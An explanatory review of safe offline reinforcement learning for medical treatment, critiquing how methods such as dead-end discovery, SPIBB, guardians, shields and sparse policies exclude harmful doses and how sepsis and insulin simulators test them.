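| 24 | 12.2% | 0.6% | 10.6% |
| 8 | 13.4% | 0.6% | 17.8% |
| 4 | 20.1% | 0.5% | 22.0% |

The false-positive rate is 0.6%, but survivors outnumber the dead by about nine to one, so at 24 hours roughly a third of the flagged treatments would come from patients who survived. About 88% of the treatments given to patients who died were not flagged.

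The table doesn't establish Fatemi and colleagues' conclusion that 12% of the treatments given to dying patients reduced their chances of survival. At 24 hours, the program flagged almost as many dying patients' states as treatments, and later it flagged more states than treatments. A very sick patient can have a low chance of survival under every option, so a flagged treatment may be the best one available. Whether a treatment reduced a patient's chances depends on how it compares with the alternatives. Fatemi and colleagues do report a gap between the doctors' choices and the five highest-valued treatments, but the same networks, trained on the same records, estimated the values of both.

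The thresholds also don't correspond to real dead-ends, where Q_D would be −1. A value of −0.25 should mean a 25% risk of death, but even that is doubtful because deaths were overrepresented in training. To make up for the small number of deaths, each training batch contained 62 random decisions and two extra final decisions from patients who died. If patients had about 13 decisions each, deaths were about five times as frequent in the batches as in the records. The thresholds were chosen from histograms that seem to come from the test patients, which would make the results look better than they would on new patients.

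Confounding by indication is a further difficulty. In 151 test patients with long enough records, doctors sharply increased fluids and vasopressors four to eight hours before the first flag. Fatemi and colleagues suggest that the treatments may have helped push patients into dead-ends. The same pattern would appear if doctors raised the doses because they saw patients deteriorating. Fatemi and colleagues reply that survivors and non-survivors looked alike until then, but that comparison covers only what the records measure. The network that summarises a patient's condition also receives the latest treatment as an input, so a jump in dose could by itself lower the estimated value and trigger the flag.

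Some patients died after a decision to stop treatment. Fatemi and colleagues count a patient as dead from the last record before an imminent death, including when staff disconnected life support or the patient asked to end treatment. In one of their three detailed cases, a nurse's notes describe the family leaning towards comfort care. A program can't determine from such records whether the patient could have been saved.

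Dead-end discovery can therefore rule out a useful drug because doctors reserve it for the sickest patients. It can also miss a dangerous treatment, because its networks tend to overestimate values, which reduces the number of flags. Fatemi and colleagues did not test the method on another hospital's patients or ask clinicians to check the treatments it advised against. They say it should warn doctors and never decide on its own.

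### Excluding what doctors rarely did

Excluding rarely logged actions, as BCQ does, removes treatment C, but it also removes good new treatments and permits harmful habits.

*Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen, 2026) describes a milder version called SPIBB. It keeps a rarely logged action at the probability the doctors gave it and moves all the remaining probability to the best of the well-documented actions. With a minimum count of five, C keeps its 0.4% from the sepsis example and A gets 99.6%. C's three lucky survivors can't raise its probability, but over 18 decisions in that state about 6.5% of patients would still receive C. The method assumes that the doctors' policy was safe.

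Sometimes a treatment is rare in patient records because it is dangerous. *Guardian-regularized Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning for Smart Weaning of Mechanical Circulatory Devices* (Tumay, Sun and colleagues, 2025) studies patients whose hearts were too weak to supply their organs with blood and who depended on a small pump inside the heart. As the heart recovers, doctors turn the pump down step by step, and reducing support too early can be fatal. The records of 379 patients contain very few cases where the pump ran at a low level while the patient was unstable, presumably because doctors avoid that combination.

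Their program subtracts a penalty from the reward when a combination of patient state and pump level is rare in the records. This penalty is soft, so the policy can still choose rare actions. The formula also adds a bonus for common combinations, which rewards the policy for repeating the doctors' habits, good or bad. A faster reduction in pump level for a stable patient would incur the same kind of penalty as a reckless one for an unstable patient if doctors had seldom tried either.

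Tumay and colleagues tested the policy in a "digital twin", a neural network that predicts how a patient's circulation will respond. Over simulated six-hour periods, the policy scored 0.69 on a measure based on blood pressure, heart rate and pulse strength, compared with 0.56 for the doctors' choices. It also made far fewer abrupt changes to the pump. The headline improvement of 82.6% is for abrupt changes in synthetic data, and the improvement on real patients' records is 73%. None of the scores measures survival, and intensive-care doctors had not yet reviewed them. Abiomed, which makes these pumps, partly funded the work.

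### Adding medical limits

*Offline Guarded Safe Reinforcement Learning for Medical Treatment Optimization Strategies* (Yan, Shen and colleagues, 2025) combines the density of the records with medical knowledge. Its method, OGSRL, has a "guardian" that classifies each combination of patient state and dose as inside or outside the region that the records cover. It checks states as well as doses because a series of ordinary doses can still lead to a condition that no recorded patient was in. The method also sets two medical limits, oxygen saturation of at least 92% and urine output of at least 0.5 mL per kilogram per hour.

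All of these are soft constraints on how often a policy leaves the covered region or breaks a medical limit, so no dose automatically gets zero probability. The medical limits also apply to the patient's condition, not the drug, so they miss damage that doesn't affect oxygen levels or urine output. For example, a vasopressor can cut off blood flow to the fingers while both readings stay normal.

The theoretical guarantee is that, with high probability, the policy will stay inside the covered region for a given number of steps. That region includes doctors' mistakes, so staying inside it does not ensure that patients will be safe. The published formula for the number of records needed is also inconsistent with its proof. For a margin of 0.01 and 95% confidence, the formula gives 13 records, while the inequality in the proof requires about 15,000. The proof also relies on the invalid inference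 that the learned region lies inside the true one because it has a smaller volume. A smaller region can still extend partly outside a larger one. The experiments use a different classifier from the one in the theorem, which was too slow for large datasets.

Yan and colleagues applied the method to 18,923 intensive-care stays for sepsis. They estimate that mortality would fall from 6.32% under the doctors' treatment to 1.38% under the learned policy. Both training and testing relied on a simulator that predicts a patient's next state from similar patients in the records, so a policy that learns to exploit the simulator's mistakes will look better in the test than it is.

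Removing parts of the method shows how easily that can happen:

| Version | Decisions that match the doctors' | Estimated mortality |
|---|---|---|
| Medical limits only | almost none | not available |
| Guardian only | 57% | 2.32% |
| Guardian and medical limits | 55% | 1.38% |

With the medical limits alone, the policy changed vasopressor doses from one step to the next about 12 times as sharply as the doctors did. Yet the simulator predicted fewer low oxygen and urine readings than under the doctors. It had no similar cases from which to predict the effects of such sharp changes, so limits on predicted oxygen and urine couldn't rule them out.

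The guardian prevents this, but choosing treatments close to those in the records doesn't necessarily improve outcomes. When Yan and colleagues added it to conservative Q-learning, agreement with the doctors rose from 79% to 91%, but estimated mortality also rose, from 4.86% to 5.53%.

### Learning from interruptions

People often stop something dangerous without saying which earlier step caused the danger. A nurse might halt an infusion when a patient's blood pressure collapses, even though the mistake was a dose given hours earlier. In *Redistribution-based Cost Inference Improves Sparse Safe Offline RL*, Gelo, Nangue Tasse and colleagues (2026) try to spread the blame for such a stop over the steps that led to it.

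A neural network reads each record from the beginning and predicts, after every step, whether someone will have to intervene. The cost of a step is how much it raises the prediction. Suppose the predictions over four steps are 0.05, 0.10, 0.60 and 0.90, and the nurse then stops the infusion. The costs are 0.05, 0.05, 0.50 and 0.40, where the last includes an extra 0.10 to bring the total to 1. The third step now has half of the cost, which the original label assigned entirely to the fourth.

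Gelo and colleagues tested this method on simulated highway driving and a robot arm that had to avoid a hazardous region. Violations fell about fivefold, with no significant loss of reward. The method also performed better than competing methods when the researchers moved the stop signals by up to 15 steps or mislabeled a fifth of the records. They didn't test it on a medical problem, and it trains the policy with a soft limit on average cost, so the probability of a dangerous action doesn't reach exactly zero.

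The costs are based on prediction, not causation. If a patient suddenly deteriorates and the doctor responds with a strong drug, the prediction jumps at that step and the method attributes part of the jump to the drug. Gelo and colleagues acknowledge that the method finds risky situations rather than the actions that cause harm. They add that records with too many unsafe cases can make the policy overcautious. Hazards that no supervisor noticed get no cost.

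A program can also infer forbidden actions from what experts decline to do. If doctors avoid a treatment that seems to offer better survival, they may know of a danger that the reward leaves out. But they may avoid it because it is expensive or unfamiliar. The inference also depends on the estimated survival. Treatment C would appear to save everyone, so the program would conclude from doctors' avoidance that it is dangerous. This would be correct, but the program would conclude the same about a cure that doctors had neglected.

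### Shields

A **shield** is a filter that removes actions before the policy chooses. Galesloot and colleagues build one from logged data. A person must specify which states are unsafe, which count as success, and which transitions are possible. The program then estimates the transition probabilities with a margin of error, and calculates each action's chance of success under the worst probabilities within those margins. It permits an action only if that worst-case chance is high enough, and all other actions get a probability of exactly zero.

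The margin for an action with N records is

η = √( ln(2/δ) / (2N) )

where δ is the accepted chance that the true probability lies outside it. Here is a simplified version for the sepsis treatments, in which each leads directly to survival or death and δ is 0.05:

| Treatment | Records | Estimated survival | Margin | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 500 | 78% | 6 points | 72% |
| B | 300 | 74% | 8 points | 66% |
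| C | 3 | 100% | 78 points | 22% |

If the shield requires 65%, it permits A and B and rules out C. It gets this result, which sparsemax failed to produce from the same records, by taking the number of patients into account.

The shield also bans good treatments that have few records. A drug that saves everyone would stay banned until the records contained 16 uses. Sepsis records average about a dozen examples for each combination of state and treatment, which gives a margin of 39 points. The real method needs even wider margins because they must hold for every transition at once, so with records of that size, a strict shield would ban nearly every treatment.

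Galesloot and colleagues tested their shield on four simulated problems, including a small maze game with two moving ghosts. In the maze, the average of the worst 1% of shielded runs was better than the average of all unshielded runs. In the frozen-lake game, shielded policies trained on little data were safe but never reached the goal. Standing still does no harm in that game, but a sepsis patient who waits for treatment may die.

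Their guarantee does not limit the total risk over many steps. The shield calculates the risk of each action by assuming that the safest actions will follow, but the policy may choose any permitted action next time. If the limit on risk is 20% and some action carries a 10% risk of disaster each time, the shield can permit it at every step. A policy that chose it 18 times would end in disaster 85% of the time. Galesloot and colleagues say they ignore past risk to keep the calculation manageable. Tang and colleagues met the same problem with their sets of near-equivalent treatments and solved it by assuming the worst permitted choice at every later step.

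*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that, on a model learned from samples, a policy is safe if and only if it obeys the paper's shield. The shield therefore bans nothing that can be shown to be safe using the model. But a treatment that is safe in reality and poorly documented stays banned until better data are available.

### Treatments banned by mistake

Treatment C, which is dangerous, and a new drug that saves everyone can have identical records, each showing three patients who all survived. Any rule that uses only those records must treat them alike, so it either permits both or bans both. Telling them apart requires outside information, such as a laboratory result, a trial elsewhere or a pharmacist's knowledge.

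The table applies three of the rules to four invented treatments. The habitual overdose is the earlier case where doctors often give 7 units and the harm appears months later, after the records end. The strong drug is the one doctors reserve for the sickest patients, evaluated here with all patients grouped together.

| Treatment | Highest estimated survival | Minimum of five records | Shield |
|---|---|---|---|
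| C: rare and harmful | permitted (wrong) | banned | banned |
| New drug: rare and excellent | permitted | banned (wrong) | banned (wrong) |
| Strong drug: helpful, given to the sickest | banned (wrong) | permitted | banned (wrong) |
| Habitual overdose | permitted (wrong) | permitted (wrong) | permitted (wrong) |

All three rules permit the overdose, because the harm isn't in the data. The shield corrects for small numbers of patients but not for confounding. The strong drug has an apparent survival rate of 54% across 1,000 records, so the shield bans it with high confidence.

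Wrong bans are also harder to notice than wrong permissions. When patients receive a harmful treatment and do badly, someone may investigate, but when patients die because a useful treatment was banned, their deaths look ordinary. If the hospital later retrains the program on its new records, the treatment will appear in them less often, and the ban will seem more justified. The program could limit the damage by labelling each exclusion as "known to be harmful" or "too little data", so that doctors know which bans to question.

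### Something has to stay permitted

A policy needs at least one permitted treatment in every state. Doing nothing is one of the 25 sepsis actions and can be the wrong one for a patient in shock, so it isn't a safe default.

Rules that each permit some treatment can together rule out every treatment. Suppose a minimum-count rule permits only treatments A and B, a pharmacist rules out A because of an allergy, and a shield rules out B because its worst case is too low. The designer has to decide in advance which rule to relax, and an absolute contraindication should take priority over a shortage of data.

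Galesloot and colleagues prove their guarantee assuming that a safe enough action always exists. When none does, their program takes the action that comes closest to the safety threshold and permits any others within a small distance of it. If the shield had required 80% survival in the sepsis example, none of the three treatments would have passed. The program would sensibly have chosen A, but the original guarantee would no longer apply.

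Falling back on the doctors' usual practice can make a rarely used treatment much more common. When the shield bans a treatment that doctors used, Galesloot and colleagues divide its probability equally among the permitted actions. If doctors gave a banned treatment 50% of the time and two permitted ones 49% and 1%, the new probabilities are 74% and 26%, so about a quarter of patients would get a treatment that doctors hardly ever used. Dividing the probability in proportion to the doctors' choices would give 98% and 2%.

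In a hospital, the program can also make no recommendation and call a doctor. The doctor then needs to know why the program excluded each option, because the exclusions may be wrong. This matters even more when the program flags a possible dead-end. Fatemi and colleagues warn against denying a patient treatment based on their flags alone. If doctors gave up on everyone the program flagged, those patients would die, and the new records would seem to confirm that the program was right.

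## What happened when such policies were tested on a simulated dosing problem?

Li and colleagues and Zhu, Wang and Nagai both tested their sparse policies on the same family of simulated patients, and in both tests the sparse policy scored higher than the full-support ones. Neither group reports how often its policies chose dangerous doses, although a simulation lets researchers count this without hurting anyone. The reward that Zhu, Wang and Nagai published also doesn't seem to penalise high doses.

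### Four artificial dosing problems

Li and colleagues built four environments, in which a patient's condition changes with each dose according to fixed formulas plus random noise:

| Environment | Possible doses | Variables per patient | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0 to 1 | 2 | a limited dose range with one best dose |
| II | 0 to 1 | 2 | a limited dose range where separate doses may score well |
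| III | any number | 8 | one best dose, with toxicity above it and too little effect below it |
| IV | any number | 8 | the same patients as in III, with a more complex reward |

The variables don't stand for real measurements such as blood pressure. In III and IV, a dose a changes each underlying value m like this:

- First four variables: new m = tanh(m + a/100)
- Last four variables: new m = tanh(m − a/100)

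The tanh function keeps every value between −1 and 1, and the program sees the values with noise added. With x = a/100, and s₁ to s₈ for the values observed after the dose, the rewards are:

- III: −exp((s₁ + s₅)/2) x² + 2(s₂ + s₃ + s₆ + s₇ + 0.5) x + s₄ + s₈
- IV: (s₁/2)³ + (s₂/2)³ + s₃ + s₄ + 2[(s₅/2)³ + (s₆/2)³] + (s₇ + s₈)/2

Both are easier to understand for a patient whose eight values start at zero. Every dose then moves the first four values and the last four by the same amount in opposite directions, and most terms cancel. Without noise, the reward in III becomes x − x². In IV it becomes m − m³/4, where m is the new value of the first four variables. The first dose then earns:

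| Dose | Reward in III | Reward in IV |
|---|---|---|
| −100 | −2.00 | −0.65 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 50 | 0.25 | 0.44 |
| 100 | 0 | 0.65 |
| 200 | −2.00 | 0.74 |
| 1,000 | −90 | 0.75 |

As described, the best dose in Environment III is 50, and the reward falls at higher or lower doses. However, toxicity doesn't build up. For this patient, a dose of 50 earns the same reward after twenty overdoses as after none, because the two groups of variables keep cancelling each other out.

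For this patient in environment IV, a higher dose always gives a higher reward and also raises m for the next step, so the best policy is to give as much as possible every time. Noise changes this only if its variance is above one third. Li and colleagues don't report the variance for environments III and IV, but it is 0.25 in I and II. Other starting values can make a moderate dose better for a while, but the formula has no term that penalises a large dose as such.

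### The quasi-optimal policy against seven rivals

Li and colleagues trained each method on 25 or 50 patients with 24 or 36 decisions each, for a total of 600 to 1,800 logged doses. They then tested each learned policy on 100 new patients for 100 decisions each, and ran every comparison 50 times. With their discount factor of 0.9, the first 24 decisions carry 92% of the weight in the score, so harm that appears later would hardly affect it.

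Their own method derives the permitted doses from the estimated values. Its main rivals were:

- SAC (Soft Actor-Critic) and BEAR, which draw doses from a Gaussian
- DDPG, which picks a single dose in each state
- CQL, the conservative method that lowers the estimates of poorly documented actions
- IQN, which estimates the whole range of possible outcomes instead of only the average

Two older methods, Greedy-GQ and V-learning, chose from 20 fixed dose levels. The sparse policy had the best returns in all four environments, and its returns varied relatively little between runs. It still had the best returns when Li and colleagues raised the number of logged doses to 10,000, although the neural-network methods improved.

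Li and colleagues explain the gap by the probability that full-support policies assign to bad doses. This can't be the whole explanation, because DDPG has no tails and still did worse. The sparse method also had an advantage in I and III because it assumes that value is a parabola in the dose, and the reward there has exactly that shape. The neural networks had to learn the shape from as few as 600 examples. But the sparse method also did best in II and IV, where the reward isn't a parabola.

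To assess safety, Li and colleagues looked at how total rewards varied across simulated patients. SAC had a heavier tail of low totals than the sparse policy. CQL and IQN had tails about as thin as the sparse policy's, even though Li and colleagues say that both give bad doses some probability. Giving bad doses exactly zero probability therefore wasn't necessary for a thin tail here. A low total can also come from noise or from a series of doses that were too small, so the tail doesn't measure how often a policy overdosed patients.

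Li and colleagues didn't set the permitted range with toxicity in mind either. The parameter μ controls the range's width, and they chose the μ that gave the highest estimated value. In environment III, this was μ = 0.05. For the zero-start patient with perfect estimates, the half-width formula then gives a range of about 41 to 59 if the program measures doses in the printed units, or 8 to 92 if it first divides them by 100, as the reward formula does. Only the second range would include a toxic threshold of 80.

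### Logs that no hospital could have

In environments III and IV, the simulated doctors chose every dose uniformly at random between −100 and 100. Half of the logged doses are therefore negative, which makes sense for a drug only if zero stands for some usual dose.

Choosing doses at random also removes the hardest parts of learning from records. In 50 patients with 24 decisions each, every ten-unit band of doses appears about 60 times, so no dose within the range is rare. The simulated doctors ignored how ill the patient was, so confounding by indication can't arise. They also gave overdoses as readily as sensible doses, so the records include the results of overdoses. A real hospital's records would lack data on the doses that have the worst outcomes in environment III. The logs contain no doses beyond 100, but in III the reward starts falling well before that point, so a learner can infer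 that higher doses are bad.

Researchers can use these logs to test whether a sparse policy learns well from nearly complete data, but not whether it would exclude a hazard that doctors had always avoided.

### Fat-to-Thin on environment IV

Zhu, Wang and Nagai used the environment they call the most challenging, with the reward formula of IV. They trained Fat-to-Thin on the records of 50 patients with 24 decisions each. In this method, a heavy-tailed policy learns from the records and a bounded policy learns from the heavy-tailed one. They ran it from ten random starting points. Each run had 500,000 training steps with batches of 256, so it used each of the 1,200 logged doses about 107,000 times.

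The published score curves compare Fat-to-Thin with three offline methods that use squashed Gaussians, namely IQL (the weighted cloning method described earlier) and its relatives XQL and SQL. Fat-to-Thin scored highest. Tuning doesn't obviously explain this result, though it might explain the results on the robot tasks. The published settings allow 12 combinations for Fat-to-Thin, 24 for IQL, and 8 each for XQL and SQL. A fourth method, SPOT, appears in the plots of the policies but not in the score curves. Zhu, Wang and Nagai say it also scored lower than Fat-to-Thin, but they exempt it from their remark that the baselines settled in a suboptimal band. The comparison didn't include Li and colleagues' method, the other sparse policy designed for these patients.

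The final policies looked quite different from one another:

| Method | Shape of the final policy |
|---|---|
| Fat-to-Thin | a narrow band of doses with zero probability outside it |
| SQL | a spike at almost a single dose |
| IQL and XQL | a wide spread |

Zhu, Wang and Nagai say that the wide spread of the baselines' doses lowers their scores and could lead to dangerous doses. That may be true of IQL and XQL, but SQL chose nearly the same dose every time, so stray doses can't explain its lower score. Its usual dose must have been worse, and cutting off the tails of its dose distribution would have changed little.

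### Which doses were dangerous?

Zhu, Wang and Nagai define danger as a cumulative dose above a preset threshold and say that the reward accounts for it, but the printed reward contains no threshold or running total. They also repeat Li and colleagues' statement that too high a dose is toxic and too low a dose is ineffective. Li and colleagues designed environment III that way, but by the printed formulas the statement doesn't hold for environment IV.

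The published results don't fit the reward formulas printed in the paper well. The final policy's doses range from roughly 0.3 to 0.8 on a scale from −1 to 1. If 1 stands for 100 units, that is 30 to 80 units, a range that includes the best dose in environment III. Under the formula for IV, the policy should have moved to much higher doses. The score axis runs from −15 to −5, but doses of 30 to 80 would give the zero-start patient a positive average reward under either formula, unless the noise is very large. The program may have used a different reward from the printed one, or the scores may be on a shifted scale. Someone could check this in the published code.

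The paper's main evidence for safety is the total reward. According to an appendix, the policy also caused no danger during training, since the lowest reward never reached zero. Under the printed formula, zero is the reward for an untreated patient when all values are zero. A policy that gave 1,000 units at every step would receive a reward of about 0.75 each time, so it would also pass this test.

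Limiting each dose also limits the total. With doses of 30 to 80 units, a patient receives between 720 and 1,920 units over 24 decisions. The bounded policy could therefore never cross a threshold of 2,000, while a Gaussian policy could. But if the threshold were 1,000, a patient who received an average of 55 units per dose would cross it at the 19th dose.

The policy couldn't learn to stop in time because the patient's variables don't include the total dose given. The first four values rise from 0 to 0.879 after five doses of 50 units, and are at 0.881 after twenty. With noise added, a program can't distinguish a patient who has had 250 units from one who has had 1,000. A designer who cared about the total would have to add it to the state.

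Since Zhu, Wang and Nagai accept that reward and safety can differ, a direct test of safety would have been useful and easy to run. They could have fixed a threshold, run each policy on several thousand simulated patients, and reported how many patients crossed it. They would also have needed a reward that doesn't fully reflect the harm, because otherwise the test would just measure reward again.

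### Insulin for twelve people with diabetes

Li and colleagues also used records from twelve people with type 1 diabetes, whose bodies make little or no insulin. The records came from the OhioT1DM dataset, which covers eight weeks for each person. The researchers learned a separate policy for each person and treated each day as a separate record. The state consisted of blood glucose, carbohydrate intake, and either movement or heart rate.

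The reward penalises glucose above 140 or below 80 mg/dL. The printed formula leaves out how far a reading is above 140, so it gives 141 and 400 the same tiny penalty. Li and colleagues presumably meant to raise the excess over 140 to the power 1.1. The penalty would then be about 4 points for a reading of 217 and about 13 for a reading of 60, which reflects the greater danger of low glucose.

They ran each method 50 times on 10 or 20 randomly selected days per person. The sparse policy had the highest estimated improvement over the recorded treatment for 9 of the 12 people. CQL did best for two of the others and SAC for one. Averaged over all twelve, the improvements were:

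| Method | Average estimated improvement |
|---|---|
| Sparse policy | 17.8 |
| IQN | 16.5 |
| CQL | 16.4 |
| DDPG | 14.8 |
| SAC | 14.3 |

Some of the nine wins are very narrow. One person's improvement was 15.4 with the sparse policy and 15.2 with IQN, and both figures varied between runs by more than this 0.2 difference. DDPG, which doesn't sample doses at random, did about as well as SAC, so random extreme doses probably explain little of SAC's deficit.

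Nobody received these doses, and the improvements were estimated using value functions fitted to the records, so a method that overestimates its own policy's value can look better than it is. Li and colleagues also chose μ using the estimated value at the start of each day, which is nearly the same quantity as the final score.

A second test measured safety more directly. It used states from the records after which glucose had left the safe range of 80 to 140, and a model fitted to predict the next state from the current one and the dose. For each policy, the model generated 1,000 next states. Glucose was in the safe range in 82.2% of them with the sparse policy, 67.3% with IQN and 44.6% with SAC.

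These gaps are far too large to be sampling noise, but they are only as reliable as the model, which Li and colleagues fitted to the same records that trained the policies. An error that makes a dose look good in training can also make it look good in the test, as with Yan and colleagues' sepsis simulator.

The choice of starting states also raises all three percentages, because Li and colleagues kept only the cases where glucose then left the range. Suppose glucose has a 50% chance of leaving the range from some state, whatever the dose. Repeating the step with the same doses would keep glucose in range in half of those cases, with no improvement in treatment. Running the recorded doses through the model would have shown how much of the 82.2% comes from this effect, but they don't report that figure.

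Nearly 18% of the sparse policy's draws still ended outside the range. The test counts readings of 145 and 40 as equally unsafe, though the first is harmless and the second is an emergency. It also covers only a single step, while injected insulin usually works for several hours.

### One permitted range of insulin doses

Li and colleagues show the doses each policy can choose for one state with a glucose of 217 mg/dL. The sparse policy gives zero probability to any dose outside the range 3.15 to 6.19. IQN's range is wider, and SAC also gives some probability to much lower and much higher doses. Li and colleagues consider the sparse policy's range moderate, enough to lower glucose without an excessive drop.

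Whether the permitted doses are right depends on the person. If they are in standard insulin units, and each unit lowers glucose by 20 mg/dL, they would bring someone who isn't eating down to between 154 and 93 mg/dL. Many people with type 1 diabetes respond about twice as strongly. For them, the smallest permitted dose would lead to about 91, and the largest could cause a life-threatening low unless they also ate. The policy takes carbohydrates into account and learned from this person's records, so the range may well be suitable. Li and colleagues don't compare the range with a doctor's limits or with the person's known response to insulin.

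The state also leaves out insulin that is still working from earlier injections. Suppose someone takes 5 units at a glucose of 217, and an hour later the reading is still 217 because the insulin has only begun to act. If the other variables are the same, the policy again permits 3.15 to 6.19 units. Each dose is within the range, but together they could cause dangerously low glucose. This danger could show up in a physiological simulator that tracks how the body absorbs insulin, but not in a model that predicts one step ahead from the same three variables.

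## Which simulated patients can test whether a policy avoids harm?

Patient simulators vary widely in which dangers they include, and some include almost none. The differences depend largely on how researchers build them.

### Equations or records

Some simulated patients are programs that use equations or rules for how the body works to calculate the effect of any dose, including doses no doctor has ever given. For example, a program with equations for how insulin enters the blood and lowers glucose can calculate the effect of 50 units as easily as 5. The result for an unusually large dose may be wrong, because researchers check such equations mostly against measurements at ordinary doses. In addition, the builders can include only dangers they already know about. A simulator that includes insulin overdoses can test whether a learning method avoids a danger missing from its training records,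 but it can't uncover an unknown danger of insulin.

The other approach is to estimate the effects of treatments from hospital records. Simulated patients then respond fairly realistically to common treatments, but the records contain nothing about treatments that doctors never give. The builder has to leave those treatments out, make up their effects, or extrapolate from similar cases with a neural network. If doctors never give a certain drug to patients with low blood pressure because it would kill them, a policy that gives it to them may look safe in the simulator. Yan and colleagues' sepsis simulator had this weakness when a policy changed vasopressor doses far more sharply than doctors do.

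Four questions help to judge whether a simulator can test for harm:

- Does it contain a treatment that is truly dangerous in some states?
- Does it score harm separately from the reward?
- Do its logged data resemble medical practice, including the gaps that doctors leave when they avoid a danger?
- Can it distinguish a policy that never chooses the dangerous treatment from one that rarely does?

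### Insulin pumps and the UVA/Padova simulator

The UVA/Padova simulator uses equations to model how food and insulin change blood glucose in 30 virtual people with type 1 diabetes (ten children, ten adolescents and ten adults). The US Food and Drug Administration accepts it as a substitute for animal tests of insulin controllers.

In *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Safer Blood Glucose Control*, Emerson, Guy and McConville (2022) used it to train policies for an insulin pump. Each policy received the current glucose level, eight earlier readings from the past four hours, and estimates of how much insulin and carbohydrate were still active. It could therefore take earlier doses into account, which Li and colleagues' policy couldn't. Every three minutes, it chose a background insulin dose of any size, while a standard formula calculated the extra doses for meals.

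The training records came from a PID controller, a simple type of formula that many commercial pumps use. It sets the dose according to how far glucose is from its target, how long it has been off target, and how fast it is changing. Emerson and colleagues tuned the controller to each virtual patient and added random noise to its doses. Each learning program received 100,000 decisions from one patient, or about 208 days of records.

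The reward was a standard risk score that penalises low glucose more heavily than high glucose. A run ended, with a penalty of 100,000, if glucose fell below 10 or rose above 1,000 mg/dL. The researchers also measured harm separately, as the time below 70 mg/dL and the share of runs that ended this way:

| Method | Time at 70–180 mg/dL | Time below 70 | Runs that ended early |
|---|---|---|---|
| PID controller | 61.6% | 0.4% | 0% |
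| TD3-BC | 65.3% | 0.2% | 0% |
| BCQ | 65.8% | 1.0% | 0% |
| CQL | 56.2% | 0.1% | 0% |
| SAC-RNN | 34.9% | 4.1% | 13.3% |

TD3-BC picks a single dose in each state and is penalised during training for straying from the logged doses. It gave patients almost an extra hour a day in the healthy range without increasing their time below it. SAC-RNN, a version of Soft Actor-Critic, learned by trial and error in the simulator. It also kept glucose too high 61% of the time, which suggests that it had learned a poor policy, so its failures don't show that random extreme doses are to blame.

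The results for adolescents show why it is useful to measure harm separately from reward. BCQ and the PID controller earned nearly the same reward, −39,932 and −40,180. But BCQ's patients spent 1.6% of the time with low glucose, or about 23 minutes a day, compared with 0.1% for the controller's patients.

The published rewards for all patients are harder to interpret because the controller's overall reward is −49,077, but the average across its three equal-sized age groups is −39,221. BCQ does better than the controller on the first figure and slightly worse on the second.

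A policy's safety depended heavily on the records it learned from. When Emerson and colleagues trained TD3-BC on records from a controller with its 20th-best settings, patients spent about eight percentage points more time below 70 mg/dL. That increase, nearly two hours a day, is itself well over the recommended limit of 4%. The policy was still safer than that controller, by 4.7 points.

The zeros in the last column don't rule out extreme events. Each method had 270 ten-day test runs, so by the 3/n rule a true failure rate of about 1.1% per run would still be compatible with seeing none. At that rate, about a third of patients would have an extreme event every year. The limit is also very loose. *Flexible Blood Glucose Control* (2025), which uses the same simulator, describes harm as life-threatening outside the range of 10 to 1,000 mg/dL, but Emerson and colleagues note that anything below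 40 is already life-threatening. A fall to 20 counts only as time below range, just like a harmless reading of 69.

The simulator leaves out exercise, stress and illness. Exercise usually lowers glucose, so a dose that is safe in the simulator could be dangerous after a long run. The simulator's logs are fairly realistic for a pump, since pumps use such controllers, but they don't show how a doctor behaves. Frost and colleagues made the time between decisions irregular in the same simulator, but they used a program trained by trial and error in place of a clinician.

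### Two simulators of sepsis

In 2019, Oberst and Sontag published a small sepsis simulator with handwritten rules. Researchers call it the Gumbel-max simulator, after a technique for estimating what would have happened to the same patient under a different treatment. Each simulated patient has four vital signs (heart rate, blood pressure, oxygen level and glucose level) and may have diabetes. Antibiotics, vasopressors and a ventilator can each be on or off, which gives eight treatment combinations. A patient dies when at least three vital signs are abnormal, so a bad choice can increase the risk of death without being fatal by itself.

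The simulator has only 606 possible states before a patient's stay ends, so a computer can calculate the results of any policy exactly. *Which Comparisons Can a Clinical Offline RL Benchmark Support?* describes how to use it to generate records of 2,000 or 10,000 hospital stays, with a simulated physician who chooses the best treatment 95% or 80% of the time. In one version, the physician rarely gives vasopressors even though they can help, so the records contain few examples of a useful treatment. Researchers can train a program on those records and then use the simulator to check what that treatment would have done.

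The same study uses random artificial problems, called Garnet problems, in which a single setting controls the effects of actions that rarely appear in the records. At one extreme, these actions always kill the patient, and at the other, they have a 50% chance of an immediate cure. A method that avoids rarely recorded actions will therefore do well at the first extreme but miss the cure at the second.

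ICU-Sepsis, the benchmark that Choudhary and colleagues built from real records, does not contain the true effects of treatments. The current version has 713 patient states and 25 actions, or 17,825 combinations. Only 2,238 of these, about three per state, appear often enough in the records to estimate their effects. For the other 15,587, the simulator uses the average effect of the well-documented actions in that state.

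An overdose that doctors never give therefore has the same effect as typical care. Choudhary and colleagues acknowledge that the benchmark simulates only reasonable treatments. A policy that picks among all 25 actions at random saves 78% of patients, the same as the clinicians' estimated policy. Choudhary and colleagues also warn that abrupt changes in vasopressor dose can disturb the heart's rhythm, but such changes harm the simulated patients only as far as the harm shows up in the averages.

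The benchmark can still show how well a program learns. When five standard methods learned by trial and error, survival ranged from 79% to 86%, compared with the best possible 88%. Offline learners use records generated by the simulated clinicians and do less well:

| Policy | Patients who get a rarely logged action | Survival |
|---|---|---|
| BCQ with a mask | 0% | 80.3% |
| BCQ without a mask | 13.3% | 80.2% |
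| IQL, restricted to well-documented actions | 0% | 79.1% |
| IQL, unrestricted | 1.5% | 79.1% |
| Clinicians | 47.6% | 78.2% |
| Random choice | 98.9% | 78.0% |

The mask gives rarely logged actions a probability of exactly zero, yet it changes survival by only 0.2 percentage points. Because of the averaging, survival stays exactly the same if a policy shifts its probability from the rarely logged actions to the well-documented ones in equal shares. The survival score therefore can't show whether a ban protects patients. The middle column does distinguish policies that never choose certain actions from policies that rarely do, but those actions are the ones that are rare in the records, not the dangerous ones.

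### EpiCare

Doctors often can't observe a patient's disease directly. *EpiCare*, by Hargrave, Spaeth and Grosenick, simulates this problem. Each patient is in one of several hidden disease states, and the program is given only the symptoms, which can look alike in different states. It chooses among 16 treatments, each of which may cure one disease and worsen the symptoms of another. If a symptom becomes extreme, the patient has an adverse event. Every disease state has at least one effective treatment, so no patient starts out untreatable.

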